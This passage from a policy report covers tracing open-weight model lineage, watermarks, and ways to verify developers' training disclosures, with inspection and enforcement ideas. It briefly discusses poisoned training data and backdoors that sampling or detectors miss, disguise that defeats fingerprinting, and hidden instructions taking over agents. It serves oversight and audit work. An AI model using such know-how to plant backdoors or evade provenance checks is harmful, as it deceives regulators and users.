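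Cosine similarity is close to 1 if two sets of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

The tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of downloading a 15-gigabyte model, and takes about two minutes without special hardware. It correctly identified all 13 models in a test on models with well-documented parents, and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families. It can also estimate the proportions in a merged model, which is an average of several others. For one merge with published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37%, 35% and 29%.

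Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, report similarly clean results with another method, including on models rearranged to hide their origin without changing how they work. But they tested it mainly on small models such as GPT-2. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that heavy retraining can also weaken some of these signals, though a newer method in the same study still worked well.

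modelDNA misses some derivatives. It found no match for a model whose makers had added layers, and deliberate disguise can defeat three of its four kinds of signal. It can identify a parent only if that parent is among the 37 base models in its reference collection. No comparison of weights can detect distillation, because the new model inherits none of the old one's weights.

A false match could damage an innocent company. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a Huawei model and an Alibaba model, while unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied copying, and no neutral body was able to rerun the analysis. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. The tool made no errors in 107 comparisons, but its true error rate could still be nearly 3%. At that rate,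 running one comparison for each of Hugging Face's 2.9 million repositories could produce about 80,000 false matches. A match should start an inquiry, and the company should get a chance to explain it before anyone publishes it.

Outsiders can't read the weights of a product like Composer 2, so they must rely on its answers. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that requires only sending a product questions. But evidence from a model's behavior can be ambiguous. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that models came close to producing in response to 250 factual prompts, and found that models trained separately on identical data resembled each other slightly more than models that shared a parent. A regulator could therefore mistake shared training data for shared ancestry.

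### Marks placed in the weights

A developer can also build a watermark into a model before releasing it. Some watermarks make the model respond in a distinctive way to a secret prompt, and others add a faint pattern to the weights. A third kind slightly changes the model's choice of words so that someone with the right key can recognize its text.

The marks in generated text tend to weaken under routine changes. *MarkTune* (2025) reports how often a detector recognized marked text when it was set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake:

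| Change to the model | Marked text recognized |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| Compression to lower precision | 75.4% |
| Removal of some weights | 83.8% |
| Merging with another model | 58.4% |

People can weaken or remove a watermark unintentionally, since they routinely compress and merge models. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a watermark that survives merging better than an earlier one. *OpenStamp* (2026) notes that training a model to follow instructions can weaken the watermark in its answers to instructions, which are what most users see, even when the watermark remains strong in general text.

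Because of false alarms, marks are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching the internet. Suppose that 100 texts out of 100,000 come from a merged copy of the marked model. The detector would find about 58 of them and wrongly flag 999 others. An investigator who already suspects one product can collect many texts from it and get a much more reliable answer.

A mark can help trace a model only if the developer added one, and Casper and colleagues found no mention of marks in the documentation of the 16 model families they surveyed. A mark also can't identify the user of an open model, because everyone downloads the same file. It can show only which model produced a text.

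### What tracking costs

Many people run open models for privacy. A clinic might use one on its own computers so that no outside company sees its patients' notes. If hosting sites had to record the name of everyone who downloads a model, the clinic would be recorded, while a criminal could avoid this by getting a copy from a friend. Duties to keep records should therefore fall on companies that sell AI products or host models for others, not on people who download them. Cloud providers could keep records for a limited time and release them only for a specific investigation.

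Paperwork would be hardest for small developers. A volunteer who merges two models may not know where either came from. The hosting site could do much of the work by scanning each upload and suggesting a parent model for the uploader to confirm. At two minutes per model, 100 ordinary computers could scan all 2.9 million repositories in about 40 days. *Don't Trust the Label* similarly recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically display the licenses of a model's components.

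Heavy duties could also push uploaders to hosts in other countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that closing access to open models, by itself, moves the security problem to places that are less visible and harder to govern. Requiring uploaders to name a parent model is a much smaller demand than closing access, and few developers would move abroad to avoid it, though requiring passports from downloaders might well drive them away. Companies could also drop useful models to avoid scrutiny. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) said the House inquiry would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The state newspaper is clearly partisan in this dispute, but replacing a cheap model does cost money.

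A public inventory could help attackers choose targets. Suppose hidden instructions can take over agents built on a certain model, and 2% of 10,000 companies use it. Without a list, an attacker would have to try about 50 companies to find each vulnerable one. With a public list, the attacker could target all 200 directly. There is little research on how much attackers would gain from this. The gain would be smaller for products that reveal their models to anyone who asks the right questions, as Cursor did.

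A company can disclose which model family its product uses, such as Qwen or Kimi, because customers need to know and attackers can often work it out. The exact version, the filters around it and the systems it connects to should stay in the company's own records. The government does not need to collect every company's records in one place, where a single leak would expose them all. For most flaws, a coordinator can publish the name of the affected model, and each company can check its own records. When naming the model would help attackers, the coordinator should first contact hosting companies and operators of critical systems privately. Those operators should have to say within 48 hours whether they use the model.

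## Checking that disclosures are true

A developer can publish a model's weights along with the training data and pipeline it says produced them. For nearly every fully open model, outsiders have to take the developer's word for this, so an official who audits the published data could be auditing data the developer never used. Zingg and colleagues warn governments to be careful about what they guarantee, because people tend to trust a model with official approval.

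### Why retraining does not settle the matter

Software developers have a good solution to the same problem, called a reproducible build. Anyone can build the program from the published code under controlled conditions and compare it, bit by bit, with the one the developer distributes. The check takes few resources, and a dishonest developer knows that anyone might run it.

Retraining a large model is expensive. For the Swiss model Apertus 70B, it would take about 4.4 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed, or about $9 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

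Someone who paid for this would still end up with different weights, because computers round nearly every result and the order of the additions affects the rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds the total of 1,008 to 1,010. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that graphics chips split long sums into thousands of parts, and that different chips combine the parts in different orders. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), training runs diverged from one another across three types of Nvidia chip, even with the same software and random seed.

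An honest developer's weights would therefore fail the comparison too, and a mismatch proves nothing.

### What inspection can miss

Officials could inspect the data directly, but they would have to rely on samples because there is far too much to read. Suppose a dataset contains a billion documents and inspectors read 3,000 at random. If none is hazardous, they can be 95% confident that hazardous documents make up less than about 0.1% of the dataset. This is a useful check on a filter, but 0.1% of a billion is still a million documents. If someone had planted 250 poisoned documents, the chance that the sample contained even one would be less than 0.1%.

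Inspecting the weights has limits too. Zingg and colleagues report that some detectors can recognize poisoned models but often fail when the planted behavior has no trigger. Finding a backdoor doesn't show who planted it, since the developer may have unknowingly collected data that someone else had poisoned.

Even when training data is fully published, it can be unclear where it came from. Other language models wrote most of the mathematics and coding answers that Nvidia used in the later training of Nemotron, and a model that learns from another model's output can inherit that model's traits. Officials could not learn how those other models were trained just by reading the answers.

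### Commitments to datasets

Before training, a developer can publish a cryptographic commitment to its dataset, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole dataset. Changing a single letter changes the fingerprint, and finding a different dataset with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. An auditor who later receives the data can recalculate the fingerprint and check whether it matches the published one. The method costs almost nothing, works for a dataset of any size and keeps the data private until the developer shows it to someone.

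*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) extends the idea to signed records of the training code, settings, software and logs, tied to a specific model file. *AIBoMGen* (2026) creates such records automatically while a model trains, but so far only for models that work with tables and images.

A commitment proves that the developer has not changed the dataset since a certain date, but not that it trained the model on that dataset. Zingg and colleagues suggest using a public source of random numbers to select which parts of the committed data to train on, and in what order. A dishonest developer would then have less control over what the model learned, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether the developer had followed the random selection.

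### Proof of learning

In proof of learning, the developer regularly saves the weights during training and records which data it used between saves. A verifier can then repeat parts of the training and compare the results, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. The verifier has to see the data for those parts. It also has to accept near matches, because reruns differ slightly even when the developer is honest, and this makes cheating easier. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers forged such proofs.

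*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a stronger version. The system records a compact summary of the weights after every training step and replays a random 1% of the steps. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it added at most 19% to the training time of the largest. Anyone can check the resulting certificate without learning the training method, and can ask whether a particular document was in the data. The protection is more complete when the training data is public.

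Replaying 1% of steps works well against cheating that affects many steps. If k steps are false, the chance of replaying at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^k

or 95% for 300 steps but only 5% for five. Liu and Sharma spread the planted data evenly through the training run in their tests, so the results are weaker evidence about a developer who concentrates it in a few steps. They also assume that the developer cannot forge the checking program, which runs on the developer's own machines. A regulator should be reluctant to rely on that.

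### Verifiable training

Verifiable training makes an auditor's rerun match an honest developer's original run exactly, so any difference is evidence of a problem. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the developer calculates with extra digits and records how it rounded the results that another chip might round differently. The auditor then retrains the model using the same rounding decisions.

If the final weights differ, the two sides compare fingerprints from halfway through the training, then repeat this within whichever half contains the first disagreement until they find the step where the two runs diverged. This takes about 17 comparisons in a run of 85,000 steps, and a judge can then rerun just that step. Srivastava and colleagues showed this on models with 23 million and 117 million parameters. The auditor needs to see all the data and pay for a full retraining.

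Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters in such a way that every type of chip does the arithmetic in the same order. Anyone can replay any of the roughly 85,000 training steps on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. The data is public, so many volunteers can share the audit. They would need a coordinator, though, because if they independently picked 85,000 steps at random, they would leave about 37% of the run unchecked.

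The training was about five times slower than usual. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used only a tenth as much data as Ai2 used for a similar OLMo model, and its model does worse on standard tests. The method also relies on Gensyn's proprietary software. *Hawkeye* (2026) might eventually help reduce the slowdown, because it exactly reproduces the main calculation of Nvidia's chips on ordinary processors without changing how the developer trains.

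An exact match proves that the developer followed the published recipe. But if the published data contains a backdoor that nobody has noticed, the model will contain it too and still pass the audit.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince anyone that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data or weights involved. Checking the proof takes seconds at most, but producing it takes a lot of computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of further training took two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a month of training would take the same hardware more than 80 years.

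*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and then answers auditors' questions with further proofs. This would work well for checking data filters, because an official could ask how many documents mention a certain virus without seeing any of them. But the developer would first have to prove the training, which costs too much.

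*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids that burden by proving only how a finished model scores on a test. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test data, so it cannot adjust the model to do well on that data. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof does not show how the developer trained the model.

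This method is unnecessary for published weights, because anyone can run the test. It could be useful for versions that a developer will not release. Moonshot, for example, might prove a score for the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that it trained with material about cyberattacks, without handing that version to a foreign government. Officials would still have to trust that the released and unreleased versions differed only in their training data. The method would also have to work for long hacking tasks, where a score is much harder to prove than on short texts.

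### Attested training

Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs there. For attested training, the chip takes a fingerprint of the training code when it starts and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The code then adds fingerprints of the data it used and the weights it produced. Anyone with the published code, data and weights can check the signed report against them. If the data is private, an auditor with permission to see it could do the same.

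According to Zingg and colleagues, developers have shown this only for small models and for further training of existing ones. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that the processor-based version is often impractical for large models. Newer graphics chips have similar protection. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, found that this protection slowed training by only 10% to 13% for models with about 40 billion parameters on a single machine with eight chips. They measured only speed, not whether the protection holds against an attacker.

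Attested training requires people to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip, which is a serious concern when the developer who might cheat has physical access to thousands of chips. Governments may also distrust a foreign chipmaker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal for both sides to run their checks on neutral computers that they both trust, which Washington and Beijing might find more acceptable.

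| Method | What it proves | Who can check it | Largest model shown | Extra cost | Does the checker see the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The dataset has not changed since a certain date | Anyone who receives the data | No limit | Almost none | Yes, when the developer shows it |
| Proof of learning, in Liu and Sharma's version | The training probably used the recorded data | Anyone | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time | Not necessarily |
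| Verifiable training | The published recipe produced exactly these weights | Anyone who can replay the training | 1.6 billion | About 5 times the training time | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Each step followed the stated procedure | Anyone | 13 billion, for single steps of further training | About 1,000 times the training time | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | The hidden model achieved the score | The auditor who chose the test | 13 billion, for the main operations | About two minutes for a short text | No training data |
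| Attested training | The stated code turned this data into these weights | Anyone who trusts the chipmaker and has the files | Small models; speed tests at about 40 billion | 10% to 13% more time | Yes, for a full check |

None of these methods can yet verify the whole training of a leading open-weight model. But officials could require commitments now, because they require few resources and a developer who doesn't make one before training cannot make it later.

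### What an authority can do now

Anyone with the weights can repeat the published tests, as CAISI did with two of Z.ai's scores. If the results differ, the authority should ask the developer for the exact settings before accusing it of lying.

**Inspectors should examine records under confidentiality.** They should ask for logs and messages from the time of the training, since a developer can easily edit a summary written for the inspection to hide problems. Bills from outside companies are even better evidence. If a developer reports training that should take about two million H100 hours but its cloud bills show eight million, it should explain the difference. Inspectors can also run the developer's data filter on a sample of the raw data to check whether it removes the reported share.

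**One check is to retrain part of the model.** Repeating 1% of Apertus 70B's training from a saved snapshot would cost about $90,000, on the same assumptions as before. The new weights would not exactly match the originals, but a large difference would need an explanation. This check could easily miss a small amount of planted data.

**Interview staff.** Inspectors should speak separately to the people who built the filter, ran the tests and approved the release, without their managers present. They can ask about tests the developer left out of its report and warnings that somebody overruled. If the answers conflict, inspectors would know which records to read next.

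Bommasani and colleagues recommend **protecting whistleblowers** as part of a "trust but verify" approach. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that false claims about data may come to light only when data workers, suppliers or consumers complain. The protection should therefore cover contractors and suppliers as well as employees. However, an American law can do little to protect people working in other countries, such as an engineer in Beijing.

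**Governments should penalize false statements.** If a developer thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine costs it $100,000 on average, so lying is profitable whenever the developer gains more than that. Fines for deliberate lies should grow with the developer's gain, while a company that promptly corrects an honest mistake should pay little or nothing. The rules also need an enforcer. Shen and colleagues note that California's law on training data names no agency to enforce it, and that the state would probably have to use its unfair competition law, under which penalties are capped at $2,500 per violation.

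American food labels show why disclosures need regular checks. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled products and found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. Shen and colleagues report that the agency nevertheless gave up random sampling and won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. An AI regulator should have a protected budget for random audits so that it cannot drop them when money is short.

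### Which claims can a test refute?

Some tests can show that a claim is false but not that it is true. If a model answers expert questions about viruses well, its developer cannot have removed all knowledge of the subject, but poor answers could have causes other than filtering. Shen and colleagues add that a model can memorize a document without reproducing it, so failing to extract the document does not prove that it was absent from the training data.

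| Developer's claim | Can a test refute it? | What would help confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model scores 60% on this test" | Yes | The exact test settings |
| "Our safeguards withstand 1,000 steps of further training" | Yes | The data and methods the developer used to attack them |
| "We removed dangerous biology" | Sometimes, if the model knows the subject well | Filter logs and samples of what the developer kept and removed |
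| "We did not train on the test questions" | Sometimes, if the model does much worse on similar new questions | A search of the training data |
| "We removed 8% of documents" | No | Filter logs and a rerun on raw data |
| "Training took 3 × 10^24 operations" | No | Computing logs and bills |
| "We have reported every safety test we ran" | No | Test logs and interviews |
| "Our data suppliers had people's consent" | No | Contracts and a way for people to complain |

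Independent researchers can check many of the claims that testing could disprove. Inspectors should spend most of their time on claims that testing can't disprove, because only inspectors can demand the records needed to check them.

### Signs that a regime is failing

A regulator can receive every required document on time and still learn very little. Shen and colleagues note that critics called California's privacy disclosures, which had no standard format, "functionally useless". A regulator could look for similar trouble in its own work once a year:

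| Sign | What to measure | A reasonable point to act |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate documents | Share of the text copied from the developer's last report, and number of claims that a test or record could refute | More than half copied after a major change to the model, or fewer than ten such claims |
| Heavy redaction | Share of required items withheld, and share of redactions that an independent reviewer rejects | The reviewer rejects more than one in ten |
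| Reports nobody reads | Share of reports that lead to a question from staff, and days until the first question | No questions about half the reports, or none before release |
| Disclosures that never change a decision | Number of releases, safeguards, warnings or purchases that changed because of a disclosure | None in a year |

The thresholds are judgments, and a regulator should adjust them after the first year. Developers can get around some of the measures. For example, they can easily reword old text, so the number of refutable claims is more informative than the share of copied text. The regulator could test whether its staff read carefully by including a mock report with a serious error among the real ones and seeing whether anyone notices.

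If the reports never change the regulator's decisions, developers may be fixing problems before they file, which would be a success. The regulator can ask developers to list any changes they made while preparing a report, and check a few against the developers' records. If a question hasn't changed what the regulator or developers do after two years, the regulator should rewrite it or drop it.
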